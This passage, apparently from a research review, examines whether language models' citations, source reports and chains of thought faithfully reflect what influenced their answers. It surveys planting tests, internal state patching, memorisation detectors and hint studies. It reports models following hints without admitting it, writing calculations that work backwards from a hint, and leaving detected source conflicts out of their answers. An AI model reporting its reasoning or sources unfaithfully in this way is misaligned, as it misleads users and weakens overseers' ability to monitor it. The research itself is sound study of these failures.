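The researchers had selected passages that the model already cited, so without the planted words it cited them 100% of the time. With the words planted, counting citations anywhere in the answer gave raw rates of 79% to 90% across the four sets of questions. These rates were high because of the selection, so they are not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation, and planting the words lowered them. When the researchers counted only citations on the sentence that the words came from, planting had a real effect of 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations on the copied statement, so their 55% need not share this artefact, but they had no control to show how much of that 55% the planting caused.

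Many commercial models' answers vary from run to run, so assuming a control of zero would be unsafe. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer repeatedly from identical inputs, and 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a particular document changed. That is as large as the planting effect on Natural Questions, so the planting test on such a model needs many control runs.

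### Training agents to find correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether reinforcement learning improves search agents' citations. In this method, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The researchers tested three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which had been rewarded mainly for correct final answers. All three started from the Qwen model used in the planting test, so the researchers could compare each agent with the model it came from.

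The researchers found no improvement over the original model. On Natural Questions, the original model followed the planted words 14.0% of the time, compared with 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% for the agents. Across all four sets of questions, the agents' rates ranged from 1.6 points below the original model's to 4.3 points above it. The study could reliably detect a difference of about 7 points, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. R-Search had a higher rate than the original model on every set, but only its 3.0-point increase on web pages was statistically significant. That increase was no longer significant when the researchers also counted citations elsewhere in the answer.

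This result is expected, since none of the three rewards depended on whether a citation named the source used. But the test was somewhat unnatural for the agents, which had learned to search over several turns but here received five passages and had to answer immediately. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the questions in one set, compared with 37% for the original model. The study also didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward.

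Other developers do reward citations. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that rewarding only correct answers lets search agents succeed through shortcuts or lucky hallucinations, and proposes a reward that takes citations into account. *DR Tulu* (2025) rewards its system when another language model judges that the cited text supports the claim. This encourages correct citations, but a post-rationalised citation to a passage that supports the claim would receive the same reward.

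Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test itself in training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute and need no judge. However, a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, which would not make its citations faithful.

### Whether a moved citation was unfaithful

If copying four words into another passage moves the citation there, the citation is sensitive to wording, but the model may still have used the original passage. In the Heath Ledger example, the article about Ledger was available both times and the answer stayed the same. The model may have read the name there both times and cited the wrong passage the second time. It may also have known the name from training and used neither passage. The planting test can't distinguish these cases because the planted words don't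 change the answer.

The first possibility requires the answer and the citation to come from partly separate processes. That is plausible, since *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found signs of this separation inside a small Llama model.

Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection. Their prompt told the model to answer using only the numbered passages, and after the planting, passage 4 did contain words from the answer, so the model could have been clumsily following instructions when it cited that passage. This explanation is weak in the Ledger example, where passage 1 states the whole fact and the planted fragment breaks off before naming the role, but stronger where the four planted words include the answer. The researchers did not check by hand how often that happened. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, so the placement may account for part of the effect.

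Wallat and colleagues point out that the test also assumes that inserting the text doesn't change how the model produces its answer. If the planted words did influence the second answer, the new citation would name a real influence, even if that source supports the answer poorly.

A newer model's citations also depend on how documents are presented, even when nothing is wrong with the documents. Selvam and Ghosh took web searches by GPT-5.4 and found pairs of documents that supported the same fact. They rewrote one document in each pair as continuous prose and again with headings and lists, keeping the content the same. The version with headings and lists received 0.50 more citations per answer on average than the prose version, while the other document in the pair lost almost none. The number of citations a document receives is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relied on it, and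 Selvam and Ghosh say they did not measure reliance. The result is not evidence of unfaithfulness, because both documents deserved a citation.

Removing the cited evidence tests more directly whether the answer depends on it. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) did this in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, using an agent that looks things up in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The agent, which ran on the 119-billion-parameter model Mistral-Small-4, correctly answered 19 of 25 questions that the model could not answer without the graph. After they removed the entries it had cited, a fresh run got only 9 right. After they instead removed an equal number of entries at random, it got 21 right.

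The cited entries clearly mattered, but the agent had also used others. It typically visited about twelve entries and cited two. With only the cited entries left in the graph, it got 17 questions right. Two stricter versions, whose answers counted only if their citations passed a check, dropped from 20 to 7 and from 18 to 6. With so few questions, only the large differences mean much.

### When memory and document agree

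The removal test worked because the model couldn't answer those questions from memory. When it can, removal is misleading. Suppose the contract specifies two months' notice, which the model has also memorized as the usual period. If a researcher deletes the clause, the model still answers "two months", so the clause seems to have had no influence, even if the model used it the first time. Deleting the memorized knowledge instead, if that were possible, would also leave the answer unchanged, because either source is enough on its own.

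Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured how badly a model's prior knowledge affects attribution methods, which score each passage by its influence on the answer. They trained three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then asked questions with six short passages attached, three from that collection and three from elsewhere. Three of the methods score passages by how likely the model finds its answer, and their scores tended to fall once the model had learned the material.

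The researchers also adapted four methods to label each passage as already learned or new. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect method would have identified only which passages the model had trained on, since the study has no independent record of which ones the model used.

The answer alone doesn't show whether a model read the information or recalled it, since both can produce the same text. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found signals inside models that indicate whether a document was probably in the training data, but they say these signals cannot establish the source of any single answer.

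Value substitution makes the passage disagree with the model's memory, for example by replacing a date with a false one, but this differs from the situation that produced the first answer. A model that gives the original date after the edit evidently knew it and preferred it to the passage, but it may still have read the date in the passage the first time. Wallat and colleagues' conditions for a faithful citation therefore allow a model to fall back on memory once someone has altered the document. A model that accepts the false date may have answered from memory before the edit, when nothing contradicted it.

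The 7-billion-parameter Qwen could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of its claims. It followed the edited passages on 191 of these, and before the edit each of those answers could have come from memory or the passages. The rates of 1.2% to 15.7% could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often these models answer from memory when the documents are accurate.

The same problem limits attempts to detect memory-based answers without editing documents. The best signals Abbas and colleagues found compare the model's predictions for the number with and without the passages. These signals averaged 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, their own version of this signal scored 0.78 overall but only 0.65 on claims the model could produce from memory, so it mostly measures what the model knew.

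They also calculated that if missing a memory-based answer is c times as bad as a false alarm, such a detector is worth using only when more than 1/(1 + c) of its flags are correct. If the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be correct, but the detector never exceeded 45%.

Whether a model resists an edit also depends on the prompt, even when the model's knowledge stays the same. When Jeripity Venkata gave newer models a single sentence contradicting a fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The rates for Claude and GPT-5.5 fell to about 85% when the models had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation. When the prompt told models to use their own knowledge, they followed the sentence 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

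These models could have mentioned the conflict, as the largest Qwen often did. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted specialist knowledge the models had shown they possessed. On multiple-choice questions, the models mostly adopted the document's answer, although they resisted blatant falsehoods more often. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini and the two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user, so they sometimes detected a disagreement between sources but left it out of the answer.

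None of the studies described here tried value substitution or the planting test on the strongest models. Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Command R+ all date from 2024, and all but Command R+ are small. Reliance on memory rose with size among the Qwen models, so today's much larger models might rely on it more. Claude and GPT-5.5 readily accepted a contradicting sentence in Jeripity Venkata's tests, which suggests the opposite, but those tests used different questions and prompts and did not ask for citations. Researchers could run value substitution on current commercial models without access to their internals, because it only requires editing the passages and asking again.

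## Intervening inside the model to find what its source reports rest on

Editing a document changes what the model reads, so it can't show which source the model used when document and memory agreed. With an open model, a researcher can instead keep the text of a conversation the same and change only the internal state the model computed from it. If the source report then changes, the report depends on that state.

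### What a model stores as it reads

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each word, or piece of a word, every layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later word, it compares that word with the earlier keys to find relevant positions, then takes in the values stored there. Together, the stored keys and values are called the key-value cache. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) point out that information moves from one position to another only through this cache.

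The numbers stored for each word depend on that word and everything before it. The question "What is the capital of France?" produces different numbers after a document about France than after a sentence about snow. A researcher can therefore copy the question's stored numbers from one conversation into another without changing the text.

### Rereading, judging or keeping a trace

*Context or Knowledge* uses this method to test three explanations of how a model produces a source report. The model might reread the document when someone asks about the source. It might compare its answer with what it learned in training, and infer that "Tokyo" must have come from the document because France's capital is Paris. Or it might use a trace left in the cache while it was answering.

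The researchers tested two sizes each of the open models OLMo 3 and Qwen3, from 7 to 32 billion parameters. They started from 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and who wrote a book, and wrote seven one-sentence documents for each. They told the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted the models' knowledge, and otherwise to answer from memory. After answering, the models had to name the source of the answer as "context" or "knowledge".

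In the earlier example about France's capital, the model answers "Paris" and reports context as its source when the document supports that answer. When the document is irrelevant, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" or "Snow melted slowly on the hills", the model still answers "Paris" but reports knowledge as its source. When the document says "The capital of France is Tokyo", the model answers "Tokyo" and again reports context.

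The researchers edited the cache after the model answered and before they asked the source question. All the documents for a fact had the same length, so the positions of later words lined up across runs and the researchers could move the stored state for those words from one run to another. The table shows the edits for the France example. The last column gives the share of reports that changed, and this share was the same for all four models.

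| Document the model read | Answer | Edit before the source question | Report after the edit | Reports changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: Tokyo | Tokyo | Remove the document | Context, as before | 0% |
| France: Tokyo | Tokyo | Replace the document with the Canada sentence | Context, as before | 0% |
| Canada: Ottawa | Paris | Replace the document with "The capital of France is Paris" | Knowledge, as before | 0% |
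| France: Paris | Paris | Copy in the question-and-answer state from the snow run | Knowledge | 100% |
| Snow | Paris | Copy in the question-and-answer state from the run with "The capital of France is Paris" | Context | 100% |

The first three rows are evidence against rereading. The models quoted the replacement sentence correctly every time, so they could read it. Yet a model that had answered "Tokyo" still attributed the answer to its document when that document mentioned only Canada. Removing the document is a slightly weaker test than replacing it, because the larger Qwen model could sometimes reconstruct the missing sentence from its own answer.

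The last two rows are evidence against the explanation that the model reports a source by judging its answer. Both runs end in "Paris", so checking that answer against memory should give the same result in each, but the reports differed depending on which state was copied in. Copying a run's own state back into it changed no reports, and neither did copying state from a run with the same kind of document, so the act of copying did not itself cause the changes.

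After the last edit, an observer would see a sentence about snow and the answer "Paris", and would guess that the model had answered from memory. The model reports that it did not, so its report rests on something beyond the visible text. This still falls short of Nisbett and Wilson's standard, which requires the report to be more accurate than the observer's guess.

The pattern also held for longer Wikipedia paragraphs, with rare exceptions. Copying the question-and-answer state changed 97.2% to 100% of reports, while at least 98.4% of context reports did not change when a document containing a false answer was removed or replaced.

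It is less clear when the trace forms. In three of the four models, copying only the question's state changed 75% to 100% of reports when both runs gave the same answer, while copying only the answer's state changed at most 3%. But the "question" in these experiments includes the formatting just before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first word. The trace could therefore form while the model reads the question or while it chooses its answer.

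A false answer changed the result in the larger Qwen model. When the model had answered "Tokyo", copying in only the question's state from the Canada run switched just 14.2% of its reports to naming knowledge as the source. The state stored with the answer may have kept the other reports from changing, or the model may have taken into account that the answer was obviously false. The researchers allow that reports may rest on a mixture of such factors, and reject only the claim that rereading or judging fully explains them.

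### Steering the report

Copying a whole block of state shows that it matters, but not which part. The researchers next looked for a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of changes to the stored numbers, that separates the two kinds of report. They did this only in the two smaller models. For each layer, they averaged the difference between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one, then added or subtracted that average:

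d = mean(V_supporting − V_irrelevant)

V′ = V ± αd

V stands for the stored values and α for the strength of the edit. When α is 1, the edit is as large as the average natural difference.

In the France example, when the model has read the Tokyo sentence and answered "Tokyo", subtracting the direction makes it report its own knowledge as the source. When it has read the Canada sentence and answered "Paris", adding the direction makes it report the context as the source. In checks on these two kinds of document, the models could still repeat their answers and quote the document after steering, so the edit had not simply made them lose track of the conversation.

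At a strength of 3, steering reversed between 98.9% and 100% of reports across the four kinds of document, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. The researchers fitted the direction on some types of fact and tested it on others, so it is not specific to capitals or painters. A strength of 1 was often too weak, changing 42.6% of OLMo's reports and 4.9% of Qwen's when the document was irrelevant, and none of OLMo's when it was relevant. Edits two or three times larger than the natural difference could push a model into a state it would never reach by itself.

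A further test avoids this problem by using only amounts that occurred in real runs. The researchers copied the full question-and-answer state from a donor run, then restored the recipient's original amount along the fitted direction:

v_new = v_D − ⟨v_D, u⟩u + ⟨v_R, u⟩u

Here v_D and v_R are the donor's and recipient's values, u is the fitted direction scaled to length one, and ⟨v, u⟩ is the component of v along u. Applying this correction and a similar one to the keys reduced the share of changed reports from 100% to 1.1% in OLMo and to zero in Qwen. Copying only the donor's component along the direction changed 97.9% of reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen.

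This component accounts for only about 12% to 16% of the squared size of the difference between the runs for values, and 25% to 36% for keys. Restoring other components chosen to match its share still left at least 94.7% of reports changed. The fitted direction therefore captures most of what affects the report in these two models.

The same direction also influences the answer. When the researchers applied it while the models were answering, with instructions that favoured the opposite source, it switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document to memory. It switched 85% and 73% from memory to the document. Random directions switched at most 4.1%, except when pushing OLMo towards the document, where they switched 24%. The state behind the report is thus connected to the model's choice of source, although steering controls that choice less reliably than it controls the report.

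### Whether the trace records use

A trace of the source could record either that the document contained an answer or that the model took its answer from the document. Both are usually true at once, and the experiments do not distinguish between them, because adding a signal that a relevant document is available would make a model both use the document and report having used it.

This matters most when the document and the model's memory give the same answer, as they do with "Paris". If the trace reflects only whether the answer was available in the context, the model would report the context as its source even when it had recalled the answer from memory.

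The researchers tried to get closer to actual use of the document by keeping the Tokyo document fixed and changing the instruction. The model answers "Tokyo" when told to trust the document and "Paris" when warned that it may be wrong. They corrected for the general effect of the instruction and fitted a new direction to the remaining difference. Applying this direction only to the answer's state, at a strength of 3, removed the context report from 72.1% of OLMo's runs and all of Qwen's runs with a Tokyo-style document. But it rarely made Qwen report context when the document was irrelevant (2.5%). The two answers also use different words, so the direction may partly represent the answer itself instead of its source.

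The rates of 0% and 100% apply only to runs that began as expected. Before any edit, the researchers discarded runs whose answer or report did not match the pattern in the France example. Between 92% and 100% of runs passed this filter, except for the smaller OLMo with irrelevant facts, where 81% to 82% passed and most failures were refusals to answer. The filter is reasonable for finding a mechanism, since an edit can only reverse a report that the model already gives, but it means the results don't measure accuracy. The study also used one wording of the source question and conversations shorter than 300 tokens, the word pieces that models process, so it doesn't show how often reports would be right in a long conversation with several mixed sources.

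### What triggers a citation

Citations are source reports too, and van Dort and Heuss investigated what makes Llama 3.1 8B add one. Each question came with a document containing either a relevant sentence, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or a sentence of the same form about something else. The instructions asked for a citation only when the information came from the document. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which would start a citation, rather than a full stop.

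They then used activation patching, which copies one piece of internal state from one run into another and measures how far the behaviour moves. For a copy from the relevant run into the irrelevant one, the score is:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the strength of the preference for a bracket. A score of 0 means the copied piece made no difference, and 1 means it restored the full preference.

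The decision to cite appears to begin with a repeated name. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and when the name recurs in the question, the model's state at that word reflects the match. Copying the state at this one word from one run to another was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Corrupting one of them, an attention head that carries information between positions, removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but no single head could produce most of it, so several conditions apparently have to hold together.

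If a model cites a document because it used that document to answer, its internal state at the answer should be among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss found that it was not, and they suggest that the citation can come from a name-matching process separate from the one that produces the answer. Their evidence does not rule out overlap between the two processes, because they also found that signals converge at the answer's last word, and they did not trace how the model produced the answer. The irrelevant sentences were about other subjects, so matching the name was enough to identify the relevant document. An irrelevant sentence that also named Uganda, such as one about its rivers, would have better tested whether the model uses anything beyond the name.

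Van Dort and Heuss gained some control over citations by changing the components they had identified. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening a stricter selection of them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On harder questions with several documents, strengthening raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. But controlling whether a citation appears does not make it faithful. Across the full set of simple questions, strengthening also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents. The patching score can't be used to verify a particular citation either, because it measures what affects the citation bracket, not where the answer came from.

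### Comparing states with and without the document

Yu and colleagues tried to detect when a model might be relying on memory, using a method they named Computational Reality Monitoring, after the psychological term. The method runs the model once with a document and once without it, subtracts one internal state from the other at selected layers, and reduces each difference to a single number. A simple classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

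On nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the classifier scored between 0.71 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Methods based only on how predictable the text was to the model scored 0.55 to 0.60. Removing measurements of the model's output barely changed the classifier's result, so its performance came almost entirely from measurements taken inside the model.

The main test used WikiMIA, a collection that treats older Wikipedia passages as seen in training and newer ones as unseen. The two groups also differ in content, and Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, could tell them apart with a classifier that counts words without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of the supposedly seen passages while wrongly flagging only 5% of the others. On BookMIA, a collection of book excerpts that Yu and colleagues used as a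 second test, the same approach scored 0.914. Text about recent events could therefore affect a model's internal state differently because of its content, not because the model hadn't seen it in training. Yu and colleagues matched passages by topic, which lowered the scores only slightly, but two passages on the same topic can still come from different years.

The labels may also be wrong, because Llama 3.1 may have trained on some of the passages labelled unseen. Its training data extends to December 2023, while the newer passages date from after February 2018 according to Yu and colleagues, or after January 2023 according to Das and colleagues.

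On a third collection, MIMIR, the detector scored between 0.485 and 0.552, about the same as guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the seen and unseen passages coming from different collections of text. But Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), who created MIMIR in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, took the seen passages from the training portion of the Pile, a large public dataset, and the unseen ones from its test portion. The detector may therefore have failed because the groups were too similar for it to exploit differences in wording. An explanation more charitable to the detector is that a model not trained on exactly that split may have seen passages from both portions elsewhere, in which case the labels would be unreliable and no detector could succeed.

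A fairer test requires a model whose training data is public. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built such a test for OLMo 2, matching texts the model saw in training with texts it didn't by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of the 18 detection methods they tried scored 0.68. They did not test Yu and colleagues' method, which might do better, but the result shows how much the usual tests can overstate a detector's performance.

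Even a perfect score would not show where an individual answer came from, because a model that was trained on a document may still take the answer from the copy in its context. Yu and colleagues therefore call for experiments in which the true source is known.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell whether the model had recalled a name from memory or read it in a passage. To force the model to use one source or the other, they removed the name from the passage if the model could recall it unaided and left it in if the model couldn't. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probe scored up to 0.96 out of 1, compared with about 0.66 for classifiers that saw only the text.

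This probe was trained on much better labels, but only on cases with a single available source. Those labels also coincide with whether the model already knew the name, so the probe could partly be detecting familiarity. It transferred to questions where the document contradicted the model's memory, which familiarity alone would explain less well. When the document agrees with the model's memory, Brink and colleagues have no independent record of which source the model used, and a high-confidence prediction from the probe could still be wrong.

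### A trace beside a shortcut

A model could hold a usable trace of its source and still cite by a shallow shortcut, because later steps don't always use the information stored in the cache. Wu and Shomali showed this in an unrelated task. Their models read which object was in each box, then an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes. The researchers hid the descriptions from the later steps, leaving only the state stored with the swap instruction. The original models named the right object at most 6% of the time. After training that changed only how they read the cache, the models did so 75% to 100% of the time. In a similar task with lines of code, the original model did use the stored state, but mainly as a pointer to where to look.

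In the same way, the state that determines a model's reply to "Where did that answer come from?" might barely affect whether it adds a citation. A model could then cite a document and, when asked, correctly say it had answered from memory. No one has shown this yet. *Context or Knowledge* did not ask for citations, van Dort and Heuss did not ask a separate source question, and the two studies used different models.

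The trace and the shortcut might also be the same thing. Both studies found that the state stored at the question matters a great deal. In the France example, a model could give every expected report by detecting whether "France" appeared in the document. The word appears in the Paris and Tokyo sentences, where the expected report is "context", but not in the Canada and snow sentences, where it is "knowledge".

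Name matching can't explain every source report. In the experiment that varied the instruction, models could read the Tokyo sentence, answer "Paris" and report that the answer came from their own knowledge, even though the document mentioned France. But that answer contradicted the document, which gave the models another clue to its source.

A document that says "France borders Spain" would separate the two explanations. It names France but doesn't give the capital, so a model that answers "Paris" must have relied on memory. If the model cites the document and also reports that the answer came from context, both the citation and the report may rest on the matching name. If it cites the document but reports that the answer came from its own knowledge, it has better information about the source and isn't using it for the citation. Copying the question-and-answer state between such runs, then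 checking both the citation and the report, would show whether they depend on the same part of the cache.

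## Planting hints to see whether models admit what influenced them

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In it, models often state what they are relying on, so it can serve as a report of their sources. Researchers can check this report by planting a hint in the question. If the hint changes the answer, they know it influenced the model and can see whether the model mentions it.

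### Calculating the acknowledgement rate

The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks the question again with a hint pointing to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Only cases where the model switches to the hinted option count. The acknowledgement rate is the share of those cases in which the model mentions the hint or, under a stricter rule, shows that it relied on the hint.

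Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 questions (the numbers here are invented). With the hint, the model switches to the hinted option on 50, and it mentions the hint in 30 of those cases.

acknowledgement rate = 30 / 50 = 60%

A model's answers can vary from run to run, however, so some of these switches would have happened anyway. Suppose the researcher repeats all 200 questions without the hint, and on 6 of them the model happens to move to the option the hint would have named. The hint then caused only about 44 of the 50 switches. If the model mentioned the hint in none of the other 6 cases, the corrected rate is higher:

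corrected rate = 30 / (50 − 6) ≈ 68%

The researcher knows that the hint caused about 44 switches but can't say which ones. Most studies of faithful citation can't show even this much when the passage agrees with the model's memory. A hint points away from the model's own answer, so researchers can tell across many runs that it caused some of the switches.

The rate also excludes the 150 questions on which the model did not switch. If the model mentions the hint on 90 of those, also 60%, then it mentions hints equally often whether or not they change its answer. A mention would then be no evidence of what influenced the model. Anyone reading the prompt could name the hint as a likely influence, as Nisbett and Wilson's observers did with the job application.

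### Twelve open models and six kinds of hint

The recent work began with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues. They reported that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open models from nine families.

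The 498 questions came from two standard tests: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint or merely mentioned it.

Five of the hints were pieces of text, which produced 10,276 switches. By Sonnet's judgement, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. None of these rates are corrected for any switches that would have happened by chance.

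The table compares Sonnet's judgements with a second method, which accepted any chain of thought that matched certain word patterns and sent only the rest to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgement | Acknowledged, by word patterns and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
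| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint moved the target option to first place, a position cue like the placement of the stockings on the right of the table. It caused only 186 switches, and Young left it out of the comparison because it adds no text for a model to mention.

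Young suggests that models are reluctant to admit deferring to an expert or to their own past answer, but have learned in training to flag anything that looks like cheating. I doubt that they are reluctant to admit deferring to the professor, because the second column shows that they mentioned the professor almost every time. Sonnet often found that the reasoning did not depend on the professor's opinion, perhaps because the model had built its own argument for the hinted option.

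The two methods also barely agreed on individual cases involving the professor. The lowest agreement between methods was 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), argues that a single acknowledgement rate is not an objective property of a model.

### Reasoning and final answer

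Most users read only the final answer, where words associated with the hint appear much less often than in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the two texts separately and found these words in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers, averaged over the 12 models. Of 10,506 cases, 55.4% had the words only in the reasoning, 32.4% in both texts, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer.

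Keyword counting could inflate this gap. The reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, with a median of 827 to 3,818 tokens depending on the model, so it has more chances to contain a listed word by accident. Some of the listed words are also common. The list for the earlier-answer hint includes "consistent", so a chain of thought that calls a result consistent with a theory counts as acknowledging the hint. Models also tend to restate the question before working on it, which can repeat the hint without admitting its influence.

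Counting keywords can also miss real acknowledgements. The keywords for the unauthorised-access hint are "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential", so an answer that begins "According to the answer key" counts as not acknowledging the hint. A single-letter answer counts the same way, although it gives no reasons.

Some of the gap is probably real, because models differed so much on the same word lists. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B used a listed word in 79.9% of its answers. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained a listed word, although 93% of its reasoning texts did. Counting the same words in the runs without hints would show how many matches are accidental, and a judge reading both the reasoning and the answers would catch paraphrases.

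### Newer models

In 2025, Anthropic wrote in the safety reports for several new Claude models that tests like these had stopped working because the models rarely used hints any more. A 2026 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this. The post, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (CoT stands for chain of thought), describes tests of 30 models, run largely by an automated research system under human direction. Every model sometimes followed hints to wrong answers. The newer Claude models did this less often than the older ones, although Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of the Claude models re-tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had some of the highest rates overall and rarely acknowledged the hints they followed.

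All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference is due to chance, because a correct hint counts only on a question the model first got wrong, and a second attempt may succeed without help. When the researchers repeated such questions without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got them right about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. When they dropped every question that a model ever got right without a hint, the median difference fell to 19 points.

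The remaining difference makes sources harder to trace. A model that follows a correct hint can often find a sound argument for the answer, so the hint need not appear in its reasoning. For the same reason, a post-rationalised citation is hard to spot when the cited passage supports the claim.

The re-test also failed to reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the main judge, it found far more acknowledgement than they had. When an older model, Claude 3 Opus, judged the same transcripts, the result was close to theirs. The choice of judge may therefore explain part of the gap between their 39% and Young's 74.8%, though Young's hints were also more explicit.

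*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) directly measured how often hints influenced 11 models without the models mentioning them. For each model, it took the share of questions on which the model followed a simple hint without mentioning it, and subtracted the share on which it chose the same option with no hint. The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5, the highest of the 11, and 3 points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it mentioned them. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but was about average at mentioning them.

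Both studies therefore find that recent GPT models mention hints unusually rarely. However, OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning, as Anthropic does for its newest models. A model may have mentioned a hint that the summary left out.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, consider a model to have failed to report a cause of its answer when it doesn't mention a hint that influenced it. They think a chain of thought must disclose the factors that were critical to the answer, though it need not describe every internal computation. In one of their examples, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a calculation ending in 4, which misleads the reader about why it gave that answer. Measurements inside the model showed that it had worked backwards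 from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that such tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out some influences, but what remains can still describe real reasoning. The three small models they tested, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where they switched answers.

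Part of their evidence comes from asking each question many times and estimating how likely the model is to mention the hint at least once in 16 tries. For the professor hint, the estimate was about 90% for a Gemma model but below 50% for the two Llama models. For the other two kinds of hint, extra tries hardly raised the likelihood.

I find this argument weak because the figure rises with the number of tries, even for a model that usually doesn't mention the hint. A model that mentions the hint 13% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent tries. But a user who reads one answer will see no mention of it 87% of the time.

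Their second experiment is better. They took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that never mentioned it, and attached it to the question without the hint:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written with hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written without hint)

For the professor hint, the effect was statistically significant for every model and set of questions. The reasoning therefore carried some of the hint's influence and was not just a justification added afterwards.

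*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this influence can build up. The researchers took chains of thought in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. They cut each one off at successive points, removed the hint and let the model continue. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. They conclude that the hint makes points supporting the hinted answer slightly more likely at each step, and that mentioning the hint would usually not help the model solve the problem.

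This is a good explanation of why a model might omit a hint without intending to deceive, but the omission can still do harm. When the researchers asked stronger models to find the flaw in such reasoning, the models often agreed with it, even though they could easily answer the question themselves.

### Hints too easy to need reasoning

A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing out any reasoning, so its failure to mention the hint may show only that the hint was easy to use. In 2025 the research organisation METR tested this with clues that the model had to work out. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* describes 131 such clues, attached to mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so lucky guesses were very unlikely. The models usually ignored the clues,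 so METR wrote a prompt that pushed the models to use them.

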